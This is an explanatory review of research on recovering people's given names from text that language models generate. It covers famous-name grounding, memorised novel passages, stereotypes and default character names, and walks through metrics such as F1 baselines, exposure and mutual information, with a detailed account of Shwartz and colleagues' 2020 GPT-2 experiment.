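# Recovering Given Names from Text Generated by Language Models: Memorisation, Stereotype and Privacy

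## Given names in text written by language models

Given name recovery is the task of guessing a person's first name from a text about them with the name removed. Researchers use this task to study large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. If a guesser can recover the name, the rest of the text must contain some clue to it, and researchers want to know how that clue got there.

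Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, gave GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, the opening words "Bernie is a". One continuation began "progressive who would advocate for a $15 minimum wage as president", moved on to the labels of a news site's share buttons and ended with an account of a Donald Trump rally. The surname Sanders does not appear in it. Someone who followed American politics in those years would very likely be able to restore "Bernie" if it were deleted. If the model had written about a teacher with two children, the same reader could only have guessed a common name.

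The prompt gave only a first name and mentioned no politician, but GPT-2 continued it with a senator's platform. Explaining how this can happen requires some background on how language models work.

### How a language model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The system picks one word, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

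Most systems choose each word by sampling, which means drawing it at random in proportion to its probability. Always choosing the most likely word produces dull, repetitive text that is the same every time. With sampling, "Bernie is a" can end differently on every run, so researchers can collect many endings for one name and look for what they share. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. In the textbook's example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95. Similarly, at a low temperature, a name that is somewhat more likely than the others is chosen almost every time.

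Language models process text as tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words, so some names stay whole while others are split. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, note that "Emily" can be a single token, while "Emilee" is split into "Emi" and "lee". They ran nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter rolls through the tokenizers of 12 models, and only 4,052 were single tokens in all of them. Names typical of men were single tokens more often than names typical of women, and names typical of white Americans more often than those typical of Black or Hispanic Americans, even after the researchers controlled for the names' frequency and length.

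The probabilities come from training. During pretraining, the main stage, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers so that the word that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Nobody marks which sentences are facts. One of Jurafsky and Martin's practice sentences ends by naming Virginia Woolf as the author of *A Room of One's Own*, and another continues "The professor said that" with "he". A model can learn a fact about one writer from the first sentence, and it may learn a habit of treating professors as men from many sentences like the second. Because the same procedure produces both, a correct guess at a name does not by itself show what made the guess possible.

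GPT-2 had only this pretraining. Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant in two further stages. In instruction tuning, they continue training the model on requests paired with suitable responses. In preference alignment, they train it on pairs of answers to favour the one marked as better, usually by people. These later stages also seem to affect the names a model writes, as in the case of Elias below.

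### From name to text and from text to name

In the Bernie example, GPT-2 was given the name and produced a description, whereas the reader starts from the description and tries to recover the name. These associations are different, because "progressive" fits millions of people even though "Bernie" may strongly suggest it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) states more precisely that if a fact links A to B by some relation, a fair test of the reverse must use the inverse of that relation. Swapping the two ends of an "A is B" sentence often yields a question that cannot be answered from the fact.

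Even when a description fits only one person, a model may be able to link the name and the description in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. When the training sentences put the name first, the model never produced the right name from the description, and gave it no higher probability than a random name. When they put the description first, it produced the right name 96.7% of the time. The pattern was milder for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of cases, but when given the parents it had correctly named, it could name the celebrity in 33%.

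GPT-3 and GPT-4 both write strictly from left to right. Masked diffusion models, which learn by filling in blanks anywhere in a text, suffer less from the problem. Berglund and colleagues also found that it disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Even so, a model that fails to recover a name may still have stored a good deal about the person.

### Who does the guessing

Studies of predictable names use three kinds of guesser, and their successes mean different things.

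A separate classifier is a small program that learns from labelled examples which words tend to go with which name. Shwartz and colleagues used such classifiers on the endings that GPT-2 and other models produced. The classifier does not need any information about Bernie Sanders. If the endings for "Bernie" mention wages and rallies more often than the endings for "Kevin", it will use that difference, whatever its cause. Its success therefore shows that the texts differ, but not why they differ.

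A language model can also guess names itself, using what it retained from training. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) masked one character's name in short passages from novels and asked GPT-4 to fill it in, a test they call name cloze. GPT-4 restored many names from some famous books. A classifier trained on a few dozen samples could hardly have done so, because the passages lacked the necessary information, which GPT-4 already had.

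Human readers draw on their knowledge of the world, which is extensive for a well-known senator and limited for most fiction. One member of Chang's team tried the same name cloze test using only the information in each passage and recovered none of the names. This is only one person's score, but it suggests that the passages contain few clues to the names. How predictable a name is therefore depends on who or what is reading, and a model may recover names that a person cannot.

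### Why a name may be predictable

The most obvious reason a given name can be recovered from generated text is that a famous person has it. After the word "Donald", the largest version of GPT-2 gave "Trump" a probability of 70.8%. The probability was still 34.1% when the text introduced Donald as the writer's best friend, which makes the president an unlikely referent. Shwartz and colleagues call this grounding, meaning that the model treats a given name on its own as a reference to one prominent person. The text that follows then describes that person's affairs, which reveal the name.

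A model can restore a missing name because it has memorised the particular passage. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, from E. L. James's novel *Fifty Shades of Grey*, the narrator curses someone for not supplying a biography of the man she is about to interview. GPT-4 correctly filled the gap with "Kate". Nothing in the paragraph favours Kate over Anna or Susan, so the model must have got the name from elsewhere. GPT-4 also restored "Okonkwo" in a passage of Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart* about planting yams with hoes and machetes, but this is weaker evidence of memorisation because the setting narrows the possible names. Character names are generally hard to predict from their surroundings, so *OWL* (2025), a later study that reuses the test, takes strong performance as a likely sign of a memorised passage.

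Stereotypes can lead a model to link a name to a description even when the description doesn't suggest a celebrity or come from a memorised passage. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had models choose which of two first names better fits a sentence with a blank. For "_ recently got in a fight with a spouse", the choices leaned further towards female-sounding names than for the average sentence, although a fight between a husband and wife involves one man and one woman. Some of their other sentences are harder to judge. A model that prefers a name popular in the 1980s for someone who "just celebrated a 45th birthday" may be right about when parents chose that name. In both cases the clue points to a group of names. A clue to gender, for example, can help a guesser decide between Jennifer and Jason, but is of little use between Jennifer and Amanda.

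Some names are easy to predict from generated text because they also refer to something else. Virginia is a state and Irma was a widely reported hurricane, and Shwartz and colleagues suppose that this is why texts generated from those two names were easy to tell from others. If a text generated from "Virginia" describes the state, it reveals the name without describing any person. This ambiguity also makes names harder to remove automatically. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) lists May, Jordan and Brown among the names that are also ordinary words, places or dates. It reports a test of 12 models on more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of something non-human, such as the Brazilian name Albanir, which resembles Albania. The models' detection rate was 20–40% lower for these names than for familiar ones,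 so a text may still contain names after a model has supposedly removed them all.

The last cause is a default name, one that a model gives to invented people far more often than human writers do. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models for a story, with no further instructions, and Elias appeared in 26.5% of the 20,000 results. The name was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of recent English-language novels. If a lighthouse keeper's name were blanked out of a machine-written story, Elias would be the best first guess. The name is rare on the web, so the models are not simply reproducing its frequency there. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) compared 20 models in four languages. They found that the favoured names vary with the model and the language, and they attribute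 the reduced variety of names to alignment training.

A recovered name is evidence of different things depending on which of these causes produced it. Famous bearers and memorised passages concern what a model has stored about particular people and texts, so they raise questions of privacy and copyright. Stereotypes concern the unequal treatment of groups. A 2023 survey cited in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) found that 19% of job applicants had altered their names for fear of discrimination. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested for unequal treatment by having models judge pairs of short biographies that were identical except for the name, one typical of white Americans and one of a minority. The questions covered employability and character, among other things. Because only the name differs within a pair, a consistent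 gap in the answers must come from the name.

Names that have a second meaning and names that models give characters by default may raise neither concern. Recovering "Irma" from a text about a hurricane exposes nobody, and Elias the lighthouse keeper is a fictional character.

The causes can overlap. "Hillary" points to a famous politician and also to a woman, so a guesser could succeed using either association. Shwartz and colleagues ruled out gender by comparing names only within the same gender. A famous bearer can also cause unfairness that group comparisons will miss. For example, the same researchers imagine software that screens job applications and rejects a candidate called Donald, whatever group he belongs to, because the model has learned to associate the name with negative language.

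### Invented people, real people and full identities

Elias is an invented character, so recovering his name can teach us only about the model. Recovering a name from text about a real person can also reveal something about that person, and the prompt's writer does not always decide whether the text will be about someone real. The prompt "Bernie is a" doesn't specify anyone, yet the resulting text describes a living senator. A text can also be about a real person even if it is false. One of GPT-2's completions for "Donald" describes Trump and other Republicans planning to rename the Supreme Court, which is false but clearly identifies which Donald is meant.

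A given name is also not enough to identify someone. Many thousands of people are called Maria, and a guesser who correctly restores "Maria" to a text may not know which of them it concerns. Linking a nameless text to the real person behind it is called re-identification, and it usually takes a combination of details. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026), a study of the European Commission's measures for anonymising Google search data, shows how such combinations can identify people. One user had typed a full name into a query about numerology and Kabbalah. The first name was rather rare and one of the two family names was unusual, and the researchers found a single match, the manager of a company in a Spanish provincial capital. The location attached to the query was in the same province. Another query contained a full name and mentioned prosthesis surgery, and the researchers found that person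 in a town's official documents.

The first name alone would probably not have led to either of them. But with Bernie, readers can identify the man from the minimum wage and the presidency before they have guessed his name.

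## How the predictability of a name is measured

To score a name guesser, researchers have to choose what text it is given and which names it can pick from, and estimate how often it would be right without the text. Studies do this differently, so 95% accuracy in one test can be weaker evidence than 50% in another.

### Accuracy and the size of the candidate set

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of texts for which the guesser picks the right name. It requires a candidate set (the names the guesser can choose from) and a baseline (the accuracy a guesser can expect without reading the texts). If each of k names has the same number of texts, the baseline is 1/k. If some names are more common than others, the baseline is the most common name's share of the texts, because a guesser can always pick that name.

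Accuracy usually falls as the candidate set grows, even if the texts stay the same. An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose the word "senator" appears in 40% of the texts that a model writes about Bernie and in 2% of its texts about any other name. A guesser sees the word in a text and has two equally likely candidates, Bernie and Kevin. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Bernie is

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.02) ≈ 0.95

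With 100 equally likely names, each of the 99 others adds its own 2% to the denominator:

0.40 / (0.40 + 99 × 0.02) = 0.40 / 2.38 ≈ 0.17

The word "senator" is rare for each of the other names, but there are so many of them that most texts containing it are about someone else. Bernie is still the best guess, with a 17% chance of being right compared with a base rate of 1%. High scores in two-name tests therefore do not mean that a reader could name the person from the text alone.

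The clue also has to appear in the text, and in this example 60% of the texts about Bernie do not contain "senator". A guesser who answers "Bernie" on seeing the word and "Kevin" otherwise is right 69% of the time in the two-name test. Among 100 names, the same clue raises overall accuracy only from 1% to about 1.4%.

It is hard to predict from a small test how fast accuracy will fall as the number of candidates grows. *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) models this decline for methods that match people to records such as face photographs, browser settings and written texts. In one illustration, a method identifies 99% of people correctly among 100 candidates and 80% among 1,000, and the model forecasts about 21% among 10,000, a much steeper fall than the first two figures might suggest. Rocher and colleagues checked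 the model on 476 curves of accuracy against group size, and its typical error was about five percentage points when it forecast results for a group ten times larger.

### Pairwise F1 and its baselines

Shwartz and colleagues tested names two at a time. They generated 50 texts for each name, trained a classifier for every pair of names of the same gender, and averaged each name's scores over all its pairs. The score was F1, which treats one of the two names as the answer to be found. If that name is Bernie, precision is the share of the guesser's "Bernie" answers that are right, and recall is the share of the Bernie texts that it catches. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

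F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of Bernie texts that the guesser labels "Bernie", FP is the number of Kevin texts that it labels "Bernie", and FN is the number of Bernie texts that it labels "Kevin". The formula leaves out Kevin texts that it labels correctly, so the baseline is higher than one might expect.

Suppose a guesser has learned nothing and answers "Bernie" at random for a fraction q of the texts, half of which are about Bernie. A formula that Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, derive for uninformative classifiers then reduces to

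expected F1 = q / (q + 0.5)

Tossing a coin (q = 0.5) gives an F1 of 0.5, and answering "Bernie" every time (q = 1) gives 0.67. Lipton and colleagues prove that always giving the scored answer is the best policy for a guesser without information, whatever the base rate. An F1 of 0.6 in a two-name test is therefore better than tossing a coin but worse than giving the scored name every time without reading the text. The average over all names in Shwartz and colleagues' tests, between 0.53 and 0.57 depending on the model, also falls between these two baselines.

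A guesser can also score below 0.67 when it has found a useful clue. The "senator" rule, applied to 100 texts about Bernie and 100 about Kevin, catches 40 of the Bernie texts and mislabels two of the Kevin texts. Its F1 for Bernie is only 80/142, or 0.56, although it is right on 69% of all the texts and on 40 of the 42 it labels "Bernie". Averaging the F1 scores for the two names corrects this. The guesser who always answers "Bernie" gets 0.67 for Bernie and 0 for Kevin, an average of 0.33, while the "senator" rule averages 0.66. Plain accuracy would work as well when both names have the same number of texts.

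Recall alone is even easier to raise, since a guesser who always gives the same answer has a recall of 1 for that answer. *Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2026) used recall to test whether texts written for queer personas are easier to recognise than texts written for others. A classifier that tended to answer "queer" would raise the recall for that group and lower it for the rest, so a reader would also want to see the precision.

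### Rank and the model's own probability

Accuracy treats a near miss like a wild guess. A guesser that gives every candidate a score provides more detail, because one can look up where the true name came in the ranking. *The Secret Sharer* (2018), a paper on secrets that neural networks memorise by accident, turned this rank into a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true one)

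Exposure is measured in bits, and each bit corresponds to halving the number of candidates. Among 100 names, exposure is 6.64 bits if the true name ranks first, 4.32 if it ranks fifth and 0 if it ranks last. The maximum depends on the length of the list. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared each sensitive item in a text, such as a name or a telephone number, with at most 63 decoys, so exposure could not exceed 6 bits. They warn that values are comparable only if the decoys are of the same kind and number. The kind matters because "Bernie" will easily outrank 63 women's names in a text full of "he" and "his".

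Ranks can also be used to calculate how accurate a guesser would be with fewer candidates. *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017) shows that this requires no new experiment if the guesser scores each name independently of the others on the list. Suppose a text's true name ranks fifth of 100, with four names above it and 95 below. Against one randomly chosen rival, the true name scores higher in 95 cases out of 99, or 96%. In a random set of ten that includes the true name, the guesser is correct only if the set contains none of the four higher-scoring names, which happens 68% of the time. With all 100 names, the guesser is always wrong. If every text in a study were like this one, the accuracy would be 96%, 68% or zero, depending on whether the guesser chose from two, ten or 100 names.

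When the guesser is a language model, researchers can get the probability it gives to the true name directly from the model. If the tokenizer splits the name, they multiply the probabilities of the pieces, for example that of "Emi" and that of "lee" after "Emi". Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, found that many linguistic studies had made a mistake at this step. In the GPT models and many others, tokens mark where a word begins but not where it ends. After "Rob", the model may continue with "ert", so the figure for "Rob" includes some of the probability of "Robert". To correct the figure, researchers multiply it by the probability that a new word begins after the name and divide it by the probability that a new word begins where the name does. For example, if a model gives "Rob" 0.10 at a point where a new word was certain to begin, and then gives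 0.70 to tokens that start another word, the corrected figure is 0.07. When Pimentel and Meister repeated two earlier analyses with the correction, the measured quantities changed significantly, but the conclusions did not.

A model that reads from left to right bases this probability only on the words before the gap. If the clue comes after the gap, the experimenter has to put the whole text in the prompt, with the gap marked, and then ask for the name.

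The raw probability is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because a common name like John is fairly likely in most contexts. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues point out that nearly all scores for memorisation compare the model's probability with some reference, and that the choice of reference decides what counts as memorised. For predictability, the natural reference is the probability of the name before anyone reads the text. The gain from reading is then

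log₂(probability after reading / probability before reading)

In the example with 100 names, finding "senator" in a text about Bernie raises the probability of his name from 1% to 17%, a gain of 4.1 bits. If the word is missing, the probability falls to 0.6%, and the gain is −0.7 bits. A text can mislead a good guesser in this way even if reading helps on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which applies a measure of this type to text that machines read, also notes that the value for a single text can be negative.

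### Mutual information and its lower bounds

The average of this gain over all texts is the mutual information between the name N and the text T:

I(N;T) = H(N) − H(N|T)

H(N) is the entropy of the name, which measures the uncertainty about it before reading the text. It is the sum of −p × log₂ p over all names, where p is each name's probability. H(N|T) is the average uncertainty about the name that remains after reading the text.

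For 100 equally likely names, H(N) is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Entropy is lower in real populations because parents favour some names. *The empirical structure of word frequency distributions* (2020) gives 4.8 bits for the 100 most frequent given names in four Scottish parishes between 1701 and 1800. *Source codes in human communication* (2019) explains that two to the power of the entropy is the number of equally likely options with the same uncertainty. For the Scottish names, this is about 28. A text that supplied 4 bits of information about a name would leave the equivalent of about six candidates from the 100 equally likely names, but fewer than two from the parishes.

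Mutual information can also be low even when a word is a striking clue to the name. Averaged over all texts, the presence or absence of "senator" provides 0.19 bits in the two-name example and 0.013 bits among 100 names, because 99 of the 100 names seldom occur with the word. A whole text contains many such clues, but their contributions do not simply add up, since a text that contains "senator" probably also contains "Senate".

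*Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error* (Zheng and Benjamini, 2016) recommends mutual information for comparing studies, because accuracy depends on how many classes the experimenter chose. The paper is about brain imaging, where researchers guess which picture a person saw from their brain activity, but the same problem applies to names. But nobody can calculate H(N|T) directly, because the true probability of every name given every possible text is unknown.

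What researchers can do is work backwards from a guesser's success. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, gives the least information that the texts must contain for a guesser to do as well as it did. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) uses it to estimate how much private information survives in texts after the removal of identifying details. For one name among k candidates, and a guesser with error rate e that does no worse than blind guessing, it becomes

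I(N;T) ≥ H(N) − h(e) − e × log₂(k − 1)

where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. A guesser who is right 95% of the time between two equally likely names shows that the texts contain at least 0.71 bits. A guesser who is right only half the time among 100 equally likely names shows at least 2.3 bits, which is more than any two-name test could show.

The inequality also limits how accurately anyone can guess a name. In the form given by *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019), it implies that nobody can pick the right name from 100 equally likely ones 90% of the time unless the texts contain at least about 5 bits of information about the name.

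The result is only a lower bound, and Zheng and Benjamini warn that it may be "a vast underestimate". The guesser may have missed clues, so its failure does not prove that the texts contain none. Counting hits and misses also ignores which wrong names the guesser chose. If it mistakes most of the Bernie texts for Hillary texts, its accuracy for Bernie is poor, but its answers still show that the texts are about politics. A table of which names the guesser confuses with which can recover some of this information.

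### Why a stronger guesser finds more

Mutual information does not account for how hard a clue is to use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so by Shannon's definition they contain a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, even though they are useless to anyone else.

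Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of prediction methods, such as all classifiers that add up weights for the words in a text. Each method f reads the text and assigns a probability to every name. The remaining uncertainty is what the best method in the family can achieve:

H_V(N|T) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(N given T) for any f in V

I_V(T→N) = H_V(N) − H_V(N|T)

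H_V(N) is the same quantity for a guesser who gets no text. If V contains every possible method, I_V is the ordinary mutual information.

Adding methods to the family cannot increase the remaining uncertainty, because the guesser can still use the old ones. Almost any reasonable family can learn how common each name is, so H_V(N) stays the same and the usable information cannot decrease. For example, if the first letters of a story's paragraphs spell "Bernie", a program that reads initial letters would recover the name every time, but a classifier that counts words would miss it.

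A guesser's stored knowledge also affects how predictable a name is, as when GPT-4 restored "Kate" in the passage from *Fifty Shades of Grey*. Reports of a name's predictability should therefore state which person or model guessed it.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) stresses that usable information, unlike mutual information, also depends on direction, so A may be easier to predict from B than B is from A. The one-way recall that Berglund and colleagues found in GPT-3 is an example.

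Researchers estimate usable information by training a guesser on some of the texts, measuring its average −log₂ probability for the true name on the others, and subtracting this from H(N). Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate's error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of texts. They also caution that a complex family of guessers can overfit by learning chance patterns in the training texts. With 50 texts per name, a large neural network may well do worse than a simple word counter, although in principle it could use more of the information.

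### Information about the group and about the name

A text may narrow the choice to women's names without favouring any one of them. Information theory can separate this from the rest. Suppose each name belongs to exactly one group G, for instance male or female. Anyone who knows the name then knows the group, so the uncertainty about the name has two parts:

H(N) = H(G) + H(N|G)

The same is true after reading the text:

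H(N|T) = H(G|T) + H(N|G,T)

Subtracting the lower line from the upper one gives

I(N;T) = I(G;T) + I(N;T|G)

I(G;T) is how much a reader can learn about the group from the text, and I(N;T|G) is how much the reader can learn about the name from the text when the group is already known.

Identifying one of 100 equally likely names, 50 men's and 50 women's, takes 6.64 bits of information, and gender accounts for 1 of them. A text that uses "she" throughout supplies that bit, which doubles the accuracy of a guess from 1% to 2%. If the only candidates are Kevin and Jennifer, the same pronoun is enough to identify the name. A study that compared men's names with women's names in pairs could therefore report nearly perfect scores from pronouns alone.

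The equation does not hold for names that both men and women have, such as Jordan. For these names, one must also subtract I(G;T|N), the information in the text about whether a particular Jordan is a man or a woman.

To measure the within-group part, one can adapt a method from *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021). One guesser receives only the group, another receives the group and the text, and the difference between their scores is what the text adds. Training the second guesser on the text alone can hide information. Suppose there are 100 names, half men's and half women's, and a text rules out half of each group but gives no clue to gender. The text alone and the group alone are each worth 1 bit, so the difference is zero. Together they reduce the 100 names to 25, which is worth 2 bits, so the text adds 1 bit to what the group provides.

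Hewitt and colleagues examined what each layer of a language model encodes about parts of speech. When they used the simpler subtraction, this information seemed to fade in later layers. Their own method showed that only the part already available from the word itself had faded.

The result depends on which groups the researcher chooses. Shwartz and colleagues' same-gender pairs hold gender constant, but results for Jose and Kevin can still reflect ethnic stereotypes, and results for Dorothy and Ashley can reflect clues to age. If gender were the only grouping, both would count as within-group information. Finer groups move more of the information into I(G;T), and when every name is its own group, the within-group information is zero.

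Even with well-chosen groups, I(N;T|G) combines several causes of predictability. Suppose that "senator" appears in 40% of the Bernie texts because the model associates the name with Bernie Sanders, "coastline" in 40% of the Virginia texts because they describe the state, and "interview" in 40% of the Kate texts because the model has memorised a scene from a novel. If each word appears in 2% of the texts for every other name, a text containing the word has a 95% probability of belonging to the associated name when there are two equally likely names, and 17% when there are 100. These probabilities and the number of bits are the same in all three cases. The formula uses only probabilities, so it cannot distinguish a famous bearer from another sense of the name or a memorised passage.

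Separating them requires a different experiment. To study memorised passages, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues randomly divide a set of documents into halves and train one model on each. They then compare the probabilities that the two models give to a sensitive item, such as a name in a student's essay. A pattern that occurs in both halves raises both probabilities, so its effect cancels out. By the same reasoning, the effects of a widely discussed senator, a state and a stereotype should all largely cancel, leaving the effect of the individual document. The method requires control over the training, which outside researchers do not have for commercial chatbots. It also cannot distinguish the effect of the senator from that of the stereotype.

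### What inflates a score

Pronouns and words like "actress" and "husband" reveal gender, which makes a name easier to guess. Comparing only names of the same gender removes this advantage. When the names differ in gender, the experimenter can replace the pronouns with "they" and delete the other gendered words. Ghosal and colleagues removed all terms for the identities they studied before training their classifier.

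**Surnames.** Shwartz and colleagues removed only the given name from the generated texts, so a classifier could recognise a text generated for "Bernie" by the word "Sanders". This is evidence that the model linked the name to a particular person, but it doesn't show whether the classifier could recover the name from the rest of the description. Researchers can test this by removing every personal name and reporting the scores before and after.

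*AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of AI agents that use web search to identify people in anonymised texts, scores guesses with a nickname dictionary, so "Rob", "Bob" and "Bobby" all count as correct for Robert. The same dictionary can help remove nicknames from a text before the test, since a text that calls Robert "Bob" still contains his name. To allow for spelling errors, *AgentDoxx* also accepts any name whose similarity to a correct form is at least 0.80 on a standard scale. That may be reasonable for full names, but "Marie" scores 0.92 against "Maria", so a test of given names needs a stricter rule. The study also counts a response as correct if any name in it is right. If a guesser can give several names, the baseline has to allow for this, because three names picked at random from 100 include the right one 3% of the time.

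If a model writes almost the same text every time it receives a certain name, a classifier can identify the name just by recognising the wording. Shwartz and colleagues sampled texts rather than using beam search, which looks for the most probable continuations, because its outputs for each name were so alike that classifying them was trivial. Researchers can also delete near-duplicates, or test the classifier on texts from a prompt that it has not seen in training. Subtler regularities may remain. Ghosal and colleagues warn that wording and structure can easily influence a classifier's accuracy, so they also compared the topics of the texts and asked people to guess the identities.

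**Small test sets.** Zheng and Benjamini stress that testing a classifier on its own training data biases the result, so some texts must be set aside for testing. If there are 50 texts for each of two names and half are set aside, the test set has 50 texts. Random guessing will then score between 36% and 64% in about 95% of such tests. With 1,000 test texts, the range narrows to between 47% and 53%. Averaging over many pairs of names helps less than it would if the pairs were independent, because all of Bernie's comparisons use the same Bernie texts. Researchers can shuffle the names among the texts and repeat the whole procedure many times to see what scores arise by chance.

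**Reporting only the top names.** If 200 names each had one such test with 50 texts, and no text contained any clue, the best name would still be expected to score about 69%. A list of the most predictable names will therefore include some that were just lucky. Shwartz and colleagues list the top ten for each model, but also give the mean and spread for all names, so readers can judge how unusual the top scores are. The firmest control is to generate new texts for the top names and score them again, because names that were lucky the first time should fall back towards the average.

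## Recovering names from texts generated about them

The method of recovering names from generated text comes from the same 2020 paper as the "Bernie is a" example. Shwartz and colleagues suspected that texts generated from a famous person's given name would share unusual words, because many of them would be about that person. If so, a program should be able to restore the missing name more easily in texts generated from "Bernie" than in texts generated from "Kevin".

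### How the experiment worked

Shwartz and colleagues started their list of names with the 100 most common men's names and the 100 most common women's names in the United States over the past century. They then added the first names of the people the American news media discussed most in 2018, such as Barack, Bernie, Hillary and Theresa (for the British prime minister Theresa May).

For each name, they then gave a language model the words "[NAME] is a" and had it write 50 endings of 150 tokens, or about a paragraph each. This produced more than 10,000 paragraphs per model. The eight models, from 2018 and 2019, were GPT, four sizes of its successor GPT-2, Transformer-XL, and two sizes of XLNet.

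The models generated text by nucleus sampling with p = 0.9. At each step, the system keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9 and draws one of them at random. In a textbook example with a four-word vocabulary, "all" (0.44), "the" (0.33) and "your" (0.15) add up to 0.92, so the method excludes the fourth word, "that". This removes the many unlikely tokens that could make a text incoherent but leaves enough choice for the 50 endings to differ.

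Next, the researchers removed the name and turned each ending into a list of numbers by a standard method called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). Each word in a text gets a weight. In the simplest version this is

weight = times the word occurs in the text × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

If "the" occurs in all 100 texts about Bernie and Kevin, its logarithm is ln(100/100), or zero, so its weight is also zero. If "senator" occurs in 20 of the Bernie texts and one of the Kevin texts, its logarithm is ln(100/21), or 1.56, and its weight in a text that contains it twice is 3.12. Word order doesn't affect the weights, so "Bernie beat Hillary" and "Hillary beat Bernie" would get the same ones.

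The guesser was a support vector machine (SVM), a type of classifier that was already old in 2020. In its simplest form, it learns one coefficient for each word, multiplies each word's weight in a text by its coefficient, and adds up the results. It then picks one of two names depending on whether the total is above or below a threshold. Many sets of coefficients might separate the training texts, and the SVM chooses the one that leaves the widest gap between the two groups.

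Shwartz and colleagues trained a separate SVM for every pair of names of the same gender. The 200 common names alone make 9,900 such pairs for each model. A name's score is the average F1 over all its pairs, so Bernie's score averages results from pairings with about a hundred other men's names. A word that separates Bernie from Kevin but not from Donald helps with only some of these pairs. A name gets a high average only if its texts differ from those for nearly every other name of the same gender.

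### A few recognisable names

In GPT2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, the average F1 was 0.966 for Bernie, 0.922 for Donald, 0.869 for Hillary and 0.832 for Barack. All four are names of American politicians who were often in the news when OpenAI collected the training text. The next highest scores were for Virginia (0.767), Christian (0.749), Jose (0.746), Irma (0.739), Joseph (0.732) and Sophia (0.717).

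Most of the other names were barely distinguishable. The mean over all names was 0.549 for GPT2-XL and ranged from 0.525 to 0.572 across the eight models, only slightly above chance (0.5). Without the top ten names, the GPT2-XL mean would still be about 0.54. The model wrote very different text about a handful of names, but its paragraphs about some 200 others were more or less interchangeable, at least judging by word counts from 50 samples.

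The researchers also compared the texts without relying on word counts. They replaced the name with a blank and ran the endings for Helen, Ruth and Hillary through BERT, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. They plotted the results in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar texts close together. The Hillary texts from GPT2-large were easy to tell from the Helen and Ruth texts. Shwartz and colleagues report similar plots for Donald and Bernie, and for the other sizes of GPT-2. A plot of three names cannot replace a score, but it makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to the SVM.

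### Other text lengths and sampling methods

An appendix to the paper repeats the test with endings of 75 and 300 tokens, and with top-k sampling at the original length. Top-k sampling draws from a fixed number of the most likely tokens, here 25. Shwartz and colleagues call the results "highly consistent". The names that reached the top ten in all four runs show that this is true of GPT-2 but not of every model.

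| Model | Main training text | Top name in the main run | Names in the top ten in all four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | fiction | Philip, 0.739 | none |
| GPT-2 small | web | Bernie, 0.853 | Bernie, Donald, Gloria, Hillary, Victoria |
| GPT-2 medium | web | Bernie, 0.884 | Bernie, Christian, Hillary, Irma, Victoria, Virginia |
| GPT-2 large | web | Bernie, 0.815 | Bernie, Donald, Theresa, Virginia |
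| GPT2-XL | web | Bernie, 0.966 | Barack, Bernie, Christian, Donald, Hillary, Irma |
| Transformer-XL | Wikipedia | Virginia, 0.761 | Virginia |
| XLNet base | web | Grace, 0.793 | none |
| XLNet large | web | Brittany, 0.808 | none |

Bernie appears in all 16 lists for GPT-2, and Donald and Hillary appear in 15 each. If each list were a random draw of ten names from 200, two lists would share 0.5 names on average, and a name common to four lists would be rare. The GPT-2 results therefore cannot be due to chance. But Jose, Joseph and Sophia each appear in only one of the four lists for GPT2-XL, which may be due to chance.

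Only one name, Hillary, appears in more than one of the larger XLNet's four lists, whereas chance alone would produce about three matches across the six pairs of lists. Brittany scored 0.808 in the main run, nearly as high as Bernie in GPT-2 large, but did not reach the top ten in any other run. A reader who saw only the main table could easily invent an explanation for Brittany's high score.

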